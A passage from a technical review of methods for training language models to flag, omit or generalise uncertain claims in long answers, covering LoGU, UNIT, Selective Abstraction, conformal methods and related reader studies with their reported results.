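1. The model answers a request such as "Tell me a bio of" someone.
2. GPT-4o splits the answer into claims and checks them as in FActScore, which gives a supported set, C_s, and a refuted set, C_ns.
3. GPT-4o rewrites some of the refuted claims as specific statements of uncertainty. "She was born in 1934" becomes "I am not sure when she was born."
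4. GPT-4o joins the supported claims and the flags into a fluent answer.

Too many flags would make the text hard to read, so a target ratio α limits them. The number of refuted claims that become flags is

min(α/(1 − α) · |C_s|, |C_ns|)

Suppose the draft about the architect has 12 supported and 8 refuted claims. With α = 0.2, the value used in the main experiments, the new answer flags 0.25 × 12 = 3 of the refuted claims as uncertain, which makes flags 20% of its 15 statements. It omits the other five refuted claims, so LoGU trains a model to omit claims as well as flag them. With α = 0.4, the new answer would flag all eight.

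The rule randomly selects which claims to flag, without favouring the details a reader is most likely to want. Each draft can yield up to five versions, so the wrong birth year may be flagged in one and omitted from another.

Some statements of uncertainty still repeat the doubtful claim. "I am not sure when she was born" leaves out the wrong year, but many other claims become statements about "whether" something happened, which tell the reader what the claim was. One training answer about Queen Suthida of Thailand includes the refuted claim that she worked as a nurse, marked as uncertain. An answer about an architect could likewise mention an invented award, and readers would then associate the architect with it for the first time.

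The model first learns to imitate these answers through supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then uses three answers to each request. For the example draft, they contain:

| Answer | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 12 | 0 | 3, in place of wrong claims |
| Middle (the original draft) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Worst | 0 | 8 | 2, in place of correct claims |

Every pair of these answers becomes a training example for DPO, which minimises

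L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | q)/π₀(y_w | q)) − β log(π(y_l | q)/π₀(y_l | q)))]

Here q is the request, y_w is the better answer and y_l is the worse one. π is the probability the current model assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the model from the end of the first stage assigns to it. The logistic function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the current model can move from the first-stage model.

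The worst answer is meant to teach the model not to flag facts it knows. But it also contains no correct claims, so the model could learn to avoid it without learning anything about flags.

### Results on biographies

Yang and colleagues use two main measures. Factual accuracy is the precision of the claims that the model states without a flag. Uncertain accuracy is the share of flags that are justified:

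UA = |C_unc^true| / |C_unc|

A flag counts as justified if it concerns a specific detail that the model gets wrong when asked about it in a short question.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B on biographies. The numbers of correct claims follow from the factual accuracy and the number of wrong claims.

| Method | Factual accuracy | Uncertain accuracy | Wrong claims | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
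| Original model | 51.9% | none | 20.4 | 22.0 |
| Prompt that asks for uncertainty | 53.8% | 65.4% | 14.9 | 17.4 |
| Prompt with ten examples | 58.7% | 69.1% | 11.7 | 16.6 |
| Prompt with ten good and bad pairs | 60.6% | 46.3% | 9.9 | 15.2 |
| Draft, then revise | 51.8% | 40.5% | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| LoGU, fine-tuning only | 58.5% | 69.7% | 11.5 | 16.2 |
| LoGU, both stages | 71.4% | 70.9% | 4.8 | 12.1 |

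LoGU removed about three-quarters of the wrong claims, but also nearly half of the correct ones. If a correct claim earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 3, and a detail flagged as uncertain scores 0, the average biography's score rises from about −17 to +10. Mistral-7B's factual accuracy rose from 38.8% to 65.4%.

Fine-tuning alone did no better than a prompt with ten examples, so most of the gain in accuracy came from preference training. The flags improved much less. Even with the simplest prompt, 65% of them were justified, though they tended to be broader, such as a statement that the model had no detailed information about someone's early life. After training, Llama's flags were more often about exact details, and 39% were about dates.

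Mistral's biographies lost 21 wrong claims on average but gained only six flags, so at least 15 of those errors were removed without a flag. A reader still can't assume that the model has mentioned every gap.

Labels from another model did less damage here than in Cheng and colleagues' experiment with short questions. When Llama3-8B was trained on data made from Mistral's answers, its factual accuracy on biographies was 69.2% instead of 71.4%. This may be because the two models fail on similar facts, or because LoGU mostly teaches general habits, such as marking the exact dates in an obscure person's life as uncertain.

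### When the model is usually right

On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, Llama's uncertain accuracy was only 47.5%. This means that slightly less than half of its uncertainty flags marked a specific fact that the model got wrong when asked directly.

Errors were also much rarer on LongFact, where 14.5% of Llama's claims were wrong before training, compared with 48.1% on biographies. If those shares roughly indicate how often a random flag would be justified, LoGU's flags were justified about three times as often as random ones on LongFact, but only one and a half times as often on biographies. The lower score on LongFact therefore reflects easier questions more than a weaker ability to identify errors.

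But LongFact is an easier set, so there is less to gain. Under the +2/−3 scoring, replacing a claim with a flag raises the expected score only if the claim has more than a 40% chance of being wrong, and Llama's flags on LongFact only just meet that threshold. For Mistral, training cut the average number of wrong claims on LongFact from 4.6 to 2.1 but also cut correct ones from 28.4 to 21.8, which lowered the score from about 43 points to 37. After training, its answers contained 5.4 flags on average, more than the 4.6 wrong claims they had contained before.

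All three of the main test sets also supplied training data, so Yang and colleagues also tested on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that were not in LoGU's training data. After LoGU training, Llama's factual accuracy rose from 77.9% to 87.3%, and its wrong claims fell from 3.9 per answer to 2.0. Simply asking for uncertainty in the prompt left even fewer wrong claims, 1.7 per answer, but judging from the scores, it also cut correct claims from about 14 to 7, while LoGU kept about 14.

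Another option is to flag uncertain claims after the model has finished writing. For Mistral's biographies, the researchers scored each claim by semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers disagree in meaning, and flagged the most uncertain 10%. Of these flags, 83.1% were justified, slightly more than LoGU's 80.7%. Factual accuracy reached only 41.7%, because most of the wrong claims fell outside that 10%. Comparing the two methods with equal numbers of flags would show which places them better.

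### How many unknown facts get a flag

Uncertain accuracy doesn't measure how many unknown facts the model fails to flag. A model that correctly flagged one award as uncertain and invented everything else would score 100%. A follow-up, *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), fixed this by listing the facts that each answer must cover. For example, a request might ask for a biography that includes the person's birth date, birthplace and awards. Each fact has a reference answer from Wikidata and a matching short question. The model counts as knowing a fact if it answers the short question correctly at least once in five attempts.

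The table shows how Llama3-8B did on the long answers after different kinds of training. The short-answer training follows Cheng and colleagues, and the long-answer training follows LoGU.

| Measure | Prompt only | Short answers | Long answers | 30% short, 70% long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown facts flagged | 1.1% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.2% |
| Known facts stated correctly | 81.6% | 73.7% | 57.6% | 65.7% |
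| Flags on unknown facts | 41.2% | 48.4% | 59.6% | 56.1% |
| Factual accuracy | 58.0% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 58.5% |
| All facts handled correctly | 50.7% | 50.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

The last row counts known facts that the model states correctly and unknown facts that it flags. After training on long answers, the model flagged about 15 more unknown facts per 100 facts, but it also correctly stated about 15 fewer known ones, which almost cancelled the gain.

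Its factual accuracy also fell, although the same kind of training had raised accuracy by almost 20 points on ordinary biographies. Mistral's accuracy rose by less than one point. The results probably differ because a model writing an ordinary biography can choose which details to include, so it can become more accurate by leaving out the difficult ones. When a user specifically asks for the birth date and the awards, the model has to either state them or flag them as uncertain.

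Training on short answers transferred poorly to long ones. The model trained this way flagged 38.6% of unknown facts in short answers but only 13.4% in long answers. The model trained on long answers flagged 71.3% of unknown facts in short ones. So a developer who has only question-level labels can't expect a model to apply what it learns from them to the separate facts in a biography.

Without training, none of the ten models tested flagged more than 6% of unknown facts in long answers, even when prompted to. GPT-4 flagged the most, but only 13.8% of its flags fell on unknown facts. Its other scores imply that about 15% of the facts were unknown to it, so it would have done about as well by placing its flags at random. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

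### Listing doubts after the answer

In *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) flag uncertain details in a list after the answer. Their method, UNIT, starts with human-written answers, which developers often use to teach a model to follow instructions. These answers are mostly accurate but contain many facts that the model doesn't know.

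UNIT finds those facts with claim-conditioned probability (CCP). For each word or word piece x in a claim, it takes the model's most likely alternatives at that point. Another model then sorts the alternatives into those that keep the claim's meaning, those that contradict it and those that make a different kind of claim. The score ignores the last group:

CCP(x) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

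Suppose the model generates "The architect was born in 1931." After "born in", it gives "1931" a probability of 0.5, "1934" 0.3 and "Lisbon" 0.2. "Lisbon" would make a claim about place, so it doesn't count, and the score for "1931" is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. The claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its words' scores, which is 0.375 if every other word scores 1.

The quarter of claims with the highest uncertainty in the whole dataset count as uncertain. As with R-Tuning-U, this share is the same however much the model knows. UNIT then makes one of two kinds of training answer. UNIT-cut removes the uncertain claims. UNIT-ref keeps the original answer and adds a section called "reflection", which takes one of three forms:

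- If no claims are uncertain, the model states that it is confident.
- If there are 1 to 10, it lists them.
- If there are more than 10, it gives a general warning that it is unsure of most of the answer.

The table shows results on biographies for two models and two sets of training data. LFRQA contains long answers in seven fields, and LIMA covers more general requests. Each cell gives scores for ordinary training, UNIT-cut and UNIT-ref, in that order. The UNIT-ref scores cover the answer but not the reflection. Informativeness is the share of comparisons won against a model trained on LIMA, with ties counting as half a win.

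| Model and training data | Claims supported | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LFRQA | 50.2% / 70.5% / 49.8% | 15.6 / 10.0 / 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LFRQA and LIMA | 46.8% / 64.3% / 45.9% | 26.3 / 12.8 / 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, LFRQA | 49.6% / 54.4% / 44.9% | 47.5 / 39.7 / 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, LFRQA and LIMA | 44.6% / 49.9% / 46.9% | 36.3 / 44.7 / 43.4 |

UNIT-cut made Llama's biographies much more accurate but less informative. Qwen's accuracy improved less, and the effect on its informativeness was mixed. The size of this trade-off is uncertain because GPT-4o, which judged informativeness, was told to ignore whether the answers were true. An invented award therefore counts as information, and removing it lowers the score.

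UNIT-ref leaves the errors in the answer, so its usefulness depends on whether its list of uncertain claims includes them. Wu and colleagues measure this with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of wrong claims that the list includes and the share of correct claims that it leaves out. A random list scores 50%, and the trained models scored between 49% and 55% on biographies. For example, a model that listed 24% of its wrong claims and 16% of its correct ones would score 54%, and a reader who checked only the listed claims would miss 76% of the errors.

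Much of the problem comes from the confidence measure, CCP. Using the CCP scores directly, with the best possible threshold, distinguished correct from incorrect claims in biographies with a balanced accuracy of only 58–66%. The models learned to predict which of their claims had high CCP uncertainty, with a balanced accuracy of up to 71%, but those claims were often correct. More training on the same labels would therefore bring limited gains.

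### Inside the text or at the end

When uncertainty is flagged inside the text, readers see the warning where it matters. If the biography says "I'm not sure when she was born", nobody can copy a wrong year from that sentence. In UNIT-ref's format, the biography gives the year as an ordinary fact and the doubt comes later, so someone who reads only the first paragraph, or copies it into another document, loses the warning.

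The list has advantages too. It keeps the guess, which may be right and gives the reader something to look up. HALT's "Unsure" marks do the same within the text. The list also keeps the prose easy to read and lets the model review the whole answer before deciding which details to list as uncertain, whereas with LoGU it has to decide as it reaches each detail.

UNIT-ref's limit of ten claims works badly for obscure subjects. If the model is unsure of 12 claims about the architect, one general warning replaces the list, and the reader can no longer tell that the model is sure of her profession but not of her awards. Listing the ten most doubtful claims, with a note that there are others, would preserve more of this information.

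Neither LoGU nor UNIT was tested with the same flags in both positions, so the effect of placement on readers remains unknown.

### How readers respond to flags

Yang and colleagues asked three annotators to rate Mistral's answers to 100 requests. The annotators rated answers from the model trained with α = 0.2 the most helpful, ahead of the original model's answers and those it gave when prompted to express uncertainty. With α = 0.6, helpfulness and fluency fell noticeably. But the annotators saw every claim highlighted as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and their instructions told them that uncertainty is generally better than an error. Ordinary readers don't know which claims are wrong, so the ratings don't measure whether marking claims as uncertain helps readers identify the wrong ones.

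In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested readers without that help. The 18 participants had to check a generated text before passing it to a teammate, with only five checks available. In one condition, every sentence was labelled as having low, medium or high support. In the other, the U-Lens system highlighted specific doubtful details and ranked them in a panel beside the text, with an explanation of each doubt.

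Participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on error-free statements when they had sentence labels, compared with 0.13 when they had U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and reported less mental effort. Participants complained that the sentence labels often marked too much of the text. U-Lens changed the flags' size, order and explanations together, so the study can't show which change helped most.

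Six participants also worried that flags broke up their reading or drew attention away from the rest of the text, and one would never have checked an unmarked sentence. With LoGU, a reader who assumed that unflagged claims were accurate would often be misled. After training, Llama's biographies still contained about five wrong claims without a flag, or 29% of the claims that the model stated as fact.

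Marking uncertainty in finer detail doesn't necessarily make readers more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw uncertainty marked on individual words, scored for each reasoning step, scored for the whole answer, or not shown at all. Marks on words made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the formats reliably improved the accuracy of participants' final answers.

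The word marks came from raw probabilities and appeared as red shading, while the step scores came from the model's own ratings and appeared in a diagram. The differences may therefore reflect the source or appearance of the scores as much as their level of detail. A word can also have a low probability just because the model could have phrased the sentence differently, which isn't a reason to doubt the fact.

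A confidence percentage may be harder to interpret than a plain sentence such as "I'm not sure when she was born." In interviews reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. In the paper's experiment with 5,151 people, indicators of confidence or sources had small effects on how people first judged an answer, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether it was correct. The paper also describes an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

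The right number of flags probably varies between readers. When Mei and colleagues interviewed people while designing U-Lens, several wanted to see only the least certain parts or to set their own threshold. LoGU can't offer this, because its developers fix the ratio before training and each flag is either present or absent. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead trains a model to give each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, so a product could flag every claim below 0.9 for a museum curator and only those below 0.6 for a casual reader.

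## Replacing an uncertain detail with a less specific one

A biography that omits or flags the architect's birth date may also leave out information the model can give reliably. Suppose the model usually generates 15 August 1931 but sometimes generates another day, or the year 1934. The exact date is a guess, but every answer is consistent with "born in the 1930s". If the date could only be labelled "known" or "unknown", the biography would either state the guess or lose the decade.

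A finer label needs a chain of statements, each of which follows from the one before:

"born on 15 August 1931" → "born in August 1931" → "born in 1931" → "born in the 1930s" → "born in the 20th century" → no statement

Each statement in the chain implies the later, less specific ones, so the later ones are at least as likely to be true. A developer can set a probability threshold and label the fact with the most specific statement that meets it, or omit the fact if none does.

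The best choice also depends on how much the reader values the lost detail. Under the +2/−3 scoring, a birth year with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.5 points on average. If the decade has a 98% chance of being right and earns 1.2 points when it is, it averages about 1.1 points, so the model should give the decade. But if the reader values a correct decade at only 0.4 points, it averages about 0.3, and the model should give the year.

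### Selective Abstraction

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply such chains to whole biographies. Their method, Selective Abstraction, edits an answer after the model has written it:

1. The model splits its answer into claims and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 100.
2. For every claim below a threshold θ, it writes a chain of less specific versions.
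3. It rates each version. The prompt includes the original claim's rating and explains that a broader statement should score at least as high.
4. A program picks the most specific version rated above θ, or drops the claim if there is none.
5. The model joins the selected statements into a fluent text.

Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps in the chains by hand and found that 96% were less specific than the previous statement and followed from it.

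They measure the result by risk and coverage. Risk is the share of claims in the edited text that a fact-checking model can't support from Wikipedia. Coverage is the share of the original information that remains. To calculate it, they need a number for how much information a claim carries:

I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| / log|E|

For a claim about a person, E is the set of all people and E_c is the set of people who fit the claim. Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" scores 0.39, "born in England" 0.28, and "is a person" 0. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information by this measure, although almost seven times as many people fit the broader claim. The database counts are rough. When a human annotator estimated coverage for 100 claims, half of the estimates differed from the automatic ones by at least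 0.05.

Raising θ lowers both risk and coverage. The table summarises this trade-off as the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 100. Lower values are better. Each cell compares deleting uncertain claims with Selective Abstraction.

| Model | Biographies: deletion → abstraction | LongFact: deletion → abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 → 7.5 | 14.0 → 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 44.6 | 36.4 → 29.0 |
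| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 → 59.0 | 32.4 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 → 40.3 | 15.8 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 → 41.1 | 30.3 → 27.3 |

Abstraction did better in all ten comparisons, by 21% on average for biographies and 13% for LongFact. Its lead was smaller, 7% and 8% respectively, over a simpler method in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim freely, without a chain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from simply allowing a vaguer claim, while the chain mainly adds control over how vague the claim gets.

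gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor in which 70% of the claims lacked support. At θ = 75, "August 4 1899" became "the 1890s", the share of unsupported claims (risk) fell to 38%, and the share of information kept (coverage) fell to 68%. At θ = 98, the text ended with "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult", risk was 17%, and coverage was 18%.

Goren and colleagues also asked which version people would find more useful. Three runs of a judge model, which could look up facts, compared 100 pairs of answers without labels showing which was which. The majority verdict favored the abstracted answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A human annotator agreed with the majority on 25 of 30 pairs. The exception was GPT-5.2, whose original answers won 12 of 20 comparisons and lost three. A model that makes fewer mistakes gains less from abstraction,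 and in many of those cases the two versions were about equally correct, so the abstracted answer only lost detail.

### Deleting claims until the text is probably right

The model assigns the threshold θ itself, and a rating of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. An earlier paper, *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024), instead uses a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Its method deletes claims until everything left is correct with a chosen probability, 1 − α.

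They first need a calibration set, a sample of prompts with answers whose claims people have checked. Each claim has a confidence score, for instance the number of five further answers that contain it. For every calibration answer, they find the lowest threshold that is safe, meaning that this threshold and all higher ones leave only correct claims. With n calibration answers, they sort these n thresholds and use the one at position

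⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Suppose there are 49 calibration answers and the target is 80%. The formula picks the 40th lowest of their thresholds. A new answer's own safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the 50 possible places in the ranking, so it has a 40 in 50 chance of being no higher than the chosen one. When it is no higher, all the claims that survive are correct.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the new prompt could just as well have been one of the calibration prompts. It holds however poor the confidence scores are, but with poor scores more correct claims must be removed, and in the worst case nothing remains. It holds only on average over prompts, so it can fail for particular groups of people, as Liu and Wu found with biographies.

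Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 hand-checked answers from each of three datasets. About 25% to 30% of GPT-4's biographies were free of errors. Raising that share to 80% meant deleting around half of the claims. On questions typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points.

Their standard is strict, since one error makes the whole text count as wrong, and meeting it by deletion can remove more than necessary. GPT-4's biography of the journalist Michael Valpy originally gave his exact birth date and birthplace. The edited version doesn't mention his birth, although a less specific detail, such as the decade, might have met the standard. If the answer is a single fact, deleting it leaves no answer.

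### A vague statement as a set of answers

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) extends the idea to single facts by treating an imprecise statement as a set of possible answers. For example, "born in the early 1930s" covers a few possible years. A refusal is the extreme case because it is compatible with every answer.

Their method builds the sets from answers sampled from the model. Suppose 55 of 100 answers about the architect give 1931, 25 give 1934 and 20 give 1952.

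1. The most common answer, 1931, forms the first set.
2. A language model adds further answers, starting with those closest in meaning to the ones already included. Here it adds 1934 before 1952. It would do so even if 1952 were more frequent, because a set of scattered answers is hard to describe.
3. For each set, a language model writes a statement that fits all the answers inside it and none outside.
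4. A setting λ fixes how many of the 100 samples the set must cover. At λ = 50 the result is "1931", at λ = 80 "the early 1930s", and at λ = 100 perhaps "the 20th century".

Jiang and colleagues choose λ with a procedure called Learn-Then-Test. For each candidate λ, they use questions with known answers to test the hypothesis that its true error rate is above a limit ε, and they keep the values for which they can reject it. With probability at least 1 − α, the error rate is then no higher than ε. They don't use the simpler sorting method because the error rate might rise at some steps. A language model writes the statements, so a later one isn't guaranteed to be strictly broader than an earlier one.

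The guarantee covers the average error rate on questions like those in the calibration set. It doesn't guarantee that any particular statement about the architect is correct, or that the statements are useful. A statement counts as correct if a grading model accepts it, and that model is instructed not to penalise a statement for being less specific than the reference answer.

With Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower edge, so the statements were not much vaguer than the target required. The same was true on Natural Questions, where the model starts out more accurate. Prompting the model to be less specific worked worse, since it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something". Jiang and colleagues also report that a small model using their method was more accurate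 on SimpleQA than GPT-4o, which gets 38% right. That comparison favors the small model, because it could raise its score by answering more vaguely.

Sampling 100 answers for every fact takes a lot of compute, so they also trained Llama 3 8B to do the rewriting. Each of the 3,770 training examples contains a claim, a required confidence level from "guess" to "certain", and the rewritten claim. They applied the trained model to individual claims from biographies, which it had not seen in training. The rewritten claims became more accurate as the required level rose, whereas the untrained model didn't reliably follow the level.

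The trained model kept the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level shown. For a man named Miguel Díaz, it kept the full birthdate, "May 8, 1994", when it was allowed to guess, and gave only the year when it had to be somewhat confident. When it had to be confident, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". That statement is useless, but a checker might well accept it.

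### One coarser version, chosen carefully

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on choosing the right claims to make less specific, even when each claim has only one broader version. Its method, compositional selective specificity, keeps each claim, replaces it with the broader version, or omits it. A scoring program estimates how well the available evidence supports each version. The method keeps the original claim if its score passes one threshold. Otherwise, it uses the broader version if that version's score passes a second threshold, and omits the claim if neither version passes.

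They choose the two thresholds on separate prompts. A pair qualifies only if the share of unsupported claims is below 10% even at the upper end of a 95% confidence bound. They then take the qualifying pair with the highest utility, which gives 1 point for a supported original claim, 0.6 for a supported broader one, 0 for an omission and −1 for anything unsupported.

The table shows results for GPT-5.4 on all 2,280 LongFact prompts, with 11,705 claims. "Detail kept" counts each original claim as 1 and each broader one as 0.6. The last row shows what the method would achieve if it always correctly identified which versions the evidence supported.

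| Method | Claims stated | Share supported | Detail kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Refuse doubtful answers entirely | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Three options, fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
| Three options, calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |
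| Three options, perfect knowledge | 11,056 | 100% | 93.6% | 0.936 |

Refusing whole answers was worse than not editing at all. Coarsening uncertain claims was only slightly better than deleting them, because the calibrated version added only about 260 broader claims, roughly 2% of the total, and otherwise kept about as many original claims as deletion did. Around 245 of the broader claims were supported and 17 were not.

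With fixed thresholds, the method made about 2,100 claims less specific and omitted another 757, although only about 900 of the original claims were unsupported. At least two-thirds of its changes therefore weakened or removed a supported claim, and its utility was well below that of plain deletion.

Even with perfect knowledge, replacing claims with broader versions would have fixed only about 250 of the 900 unsupported claims, because the broader versions of the rest were also unsupported. A longer chain of increasingly broad versions might fix more, but some false claims are wrong at every level of detail worth stating.

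### Training a model to choose its own level of detail

With gpt-oss-20b, the editing in Selective Abstraction raised the average wait for a biography from about 9 seconds to 80. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) instead train models to answer at the right level of detail straight away. They tested four models on questions about single facts.

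Most of the training data concerns when and where 1,640 well-known people were born and died. For each question, the model gives 20 answers, and the target is the most specific value that at least 16 of them support. If the answers give different days in 1931, the target is "1931". If they name different Portuguese cities, it is "Portugal". If no value has the support of 16 answers, the target is "I don't know". The correct answer is not used to choose the target, so the targets reflect what the model tends to answer.

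A small second source is GRANOLA-EQ, a dataset by Yona, Aharoni and Geva that lists correct answers at several levels of detail. If the question is who wrote *The Golden Gate*, the answers are "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist". Here the target is the most specific answer to which the model assigns a higher probability than to any of 20 wrong alternatives, provided every broader answer also passes this test.

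Ellinger and Groh score a correct answer by how far it narrows the possibilities. A correct day earns 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A correct city earns 1 and a country 0.51. An abstention scores 0 and any error −1. Scores in the table are multiplied by 100. "Fixed level" means reducing all the original model's answers to the same level of detail, such as the year or the country. The researchers chose the level that scored best on the test questions after seeing the results, which makes this baseline hard to beat.

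| Model | Dates: original / fixed level / trained | Places: original / fixed level / trained |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 / 3.4 / 3.5 | −34.1 / −7.8 / 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 / 15.0 / 29.6 | −12.0 / −4.0 / 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 / 29.3 / 37.5 | −19.3 / −7.8 / 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 / 29.9 / 15.5 | 19.2 / 19.2 / 16.5 |

The three smaller models beat the fixed level on both kinds of question, though LFM's lead on dates is negligible. They must have learned something about when to be vague, beyond a general habit of giving years instead of days. Gemma, the largest model, would have done better on dates by always giving just the year.

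The researchers then tried four kinds of question that were not in the training data: who wrote a book, who someone's spouse is, who owns something, and which record label represents an artist. They compared the models with two trivial strategies, always answering "I don't know" and always giving a generic answer that is guaranteed to be true, such as "the book was written by an author". All figures are percentages, measured before and after training.

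| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct and more specific than the generic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 6.8 → 38.3 | 92.8 → 48.5 | 0.4 → 13.2 | 6.8 → 33.0 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 11.6 → 36.3 | 88.4 → 58.3 | 0.0 → 5.4 | 11.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.3 → 52.8 | 79.2 → 44.2 | 0.5 → 3.0 | 20.3 → 32.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.4 → 36.2 | 23.7 → 61.0 | 50.9 → 2.8 | 25.2 → 31.8 |

Training made all four models correct more often, but only Qwen ended up with more correct answers than wrong ones. For a reader who prefers no answer to a wrong one, the other three would still do worse than a program that always abstains. The generic answers did better than every model, before and after training, because they are never wrong. More than a third of Qwen's correct answers were no more specific than the generic one.

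Gemma got worse overall. Before training, it abstained on half of these questions; afterward, it almost never did. For every 100 questions, it gave 11 more correct answers and 37 more wrong ones. Even if a vague correct answer earned the full 2 points, its total under the +2/−3 scoring would fall from about −20 points to −110.

The training targets may explain part of this. Only about 2% of Gemma's targets were "I don't know", compared with about a fifth of LFM's, because Gemma's repeated answers usually agreed. But answers also agree when the model makes the same error every time. All 20 of Gemma's answers gave the chemist Harold Urey's birth year as 1898 instead of 1893. After training, Gemma dropped the day and month but kept the wrong year.

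Still, on these questions and two other test sets, all four models were more likely to give a less specific answer when the original model had been less confident in its answer. The odds were between 1.3 and 11 times higher for the least confident quarter of answers than for the most confident quarter.

### Where a broader claim doesn't help

Some facts have no useful broader form. The question "Did she design the town library?" has two possible answers, and a statement compatible with both is uninformative. The model can replace the name of the architect's teacher with "a Portuguese architect", but that doesn't help a reader who wants to look him up. If the model has made up a prize, even the broader claim "she won an award" may be false.

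Fixed levels can also make an answer less specific than necessary. A model whose guesses are split between 1929 and 1931 can't safely name either decade, and the next level up is the century. "Around 1930" would be nearly as safe and much more informative. Jiang and colleagues' sets can produce statements like this because they start from the model's guesses. Ellinger and Groh's scoring treats an answer such as "either A or B" as impossible to evaluate.

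How well these methods score depends on the value given to a vague claim, which differs between studies. Replacing a city with a country keeps about 70% of the information in Goren and colleagues' London example and 51% in Ellinger and Groh's scoring. Huang and colleagues count every broader claim as keeping 60%, whether it drops the day from a date or replaces a city with a continent. None of these numbers comes from asking readers what they needed.

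The penalty for errors matters at least as much. When Ellinger and Groh scored a wrong answer as 0 instead of −1, training lowered the scores on places for all four models, and on dates for Qwen. A model loses nothing by guessing the city if wrong answers aren't penalized.

Readers also can't always tell why a claim is vague. Someone who reads that the architect was born in the 1930s may assume that the writer was being brief, or that nobody knows the year. Goren and colleagues recommend telling users in high-stakes settings when a system has made a claim less specific. The model could do this in the same sentence: "She was born in the 1930s, but I'm not sure of the year." Ellinger and Groh suggest combining broader answers with expressions of uncertainty in this way, but haven't yet trained a model to do it.

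## Rewarding long answers fact by fact

Developers can teach a model to omit a detail, flag it as uncertain or state it less precisely by training it on example answers, but those answers must handle every claim correctly. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such examples because it scores the model's own answers.

Suppose a model writes four drafts about the Portuguese architect. Under the +2/−3 scoring, a draft with her profession, her country, a wrong birth year and two invented awards scores −5. A draft with only her profession and country scores 4, one that adds the right birth year scores 6, and a refusal scores 0. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each draft with the average of its group, here 1.25. It makes drafts above the average more likely and drafts below it less likely. The profession appears in both drafts above the average and one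 below it, but the awards appear only in the one below. Over many prompts, the model learns to leave such awards out. This works only if the model already writes partial biographies sometimes, because GRPO can only reinforce drafts the model produces.

### When the reward model doesn't know either

Kang and colleagues used this scoring for long answers in 2024. FActScore could count the correct and incorrect facts, but it was too slow to check every answer during training. They therefore trained a second language model, called a reward model, to predict the score from the prompt and the answer. But a reward model has gaps in its knowledge too, and if it learned nothing about the architect, it can't distinguish a real award from an invented one.

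They argue that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. An award with a 20% chance of being right should earn −2 points on average. If the reward model scores it as though the chance were 70%, it earns 0.5, and training makes the language model name more awards like it. If the reward model instead scores a birth year with a 70% chance of being right as though the chance were 50%, the language model only learns to leave out a fact worth half a point on average.

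A reward model also falls back on a "blind guess" for unfamiliar claims, and its training data determines what that guess is. The standard reward model in the experiment learned from answers by GPT-3.5, which had learned many facts that the smaller Llama 2 7B hadn't. Some unfamiliar claims in that data therefore had high scores, and the reward model came to overrate unfamiliar claims in general. Kang and colleagues built a "conservative" one in four steps:

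1. Fine-tune the pretrained model to write biographies.
2. Have it answer a set of prompts.
3. Score the answers with FActScore.
4. Train the reward model on those scores, starting from the same pretrained model.

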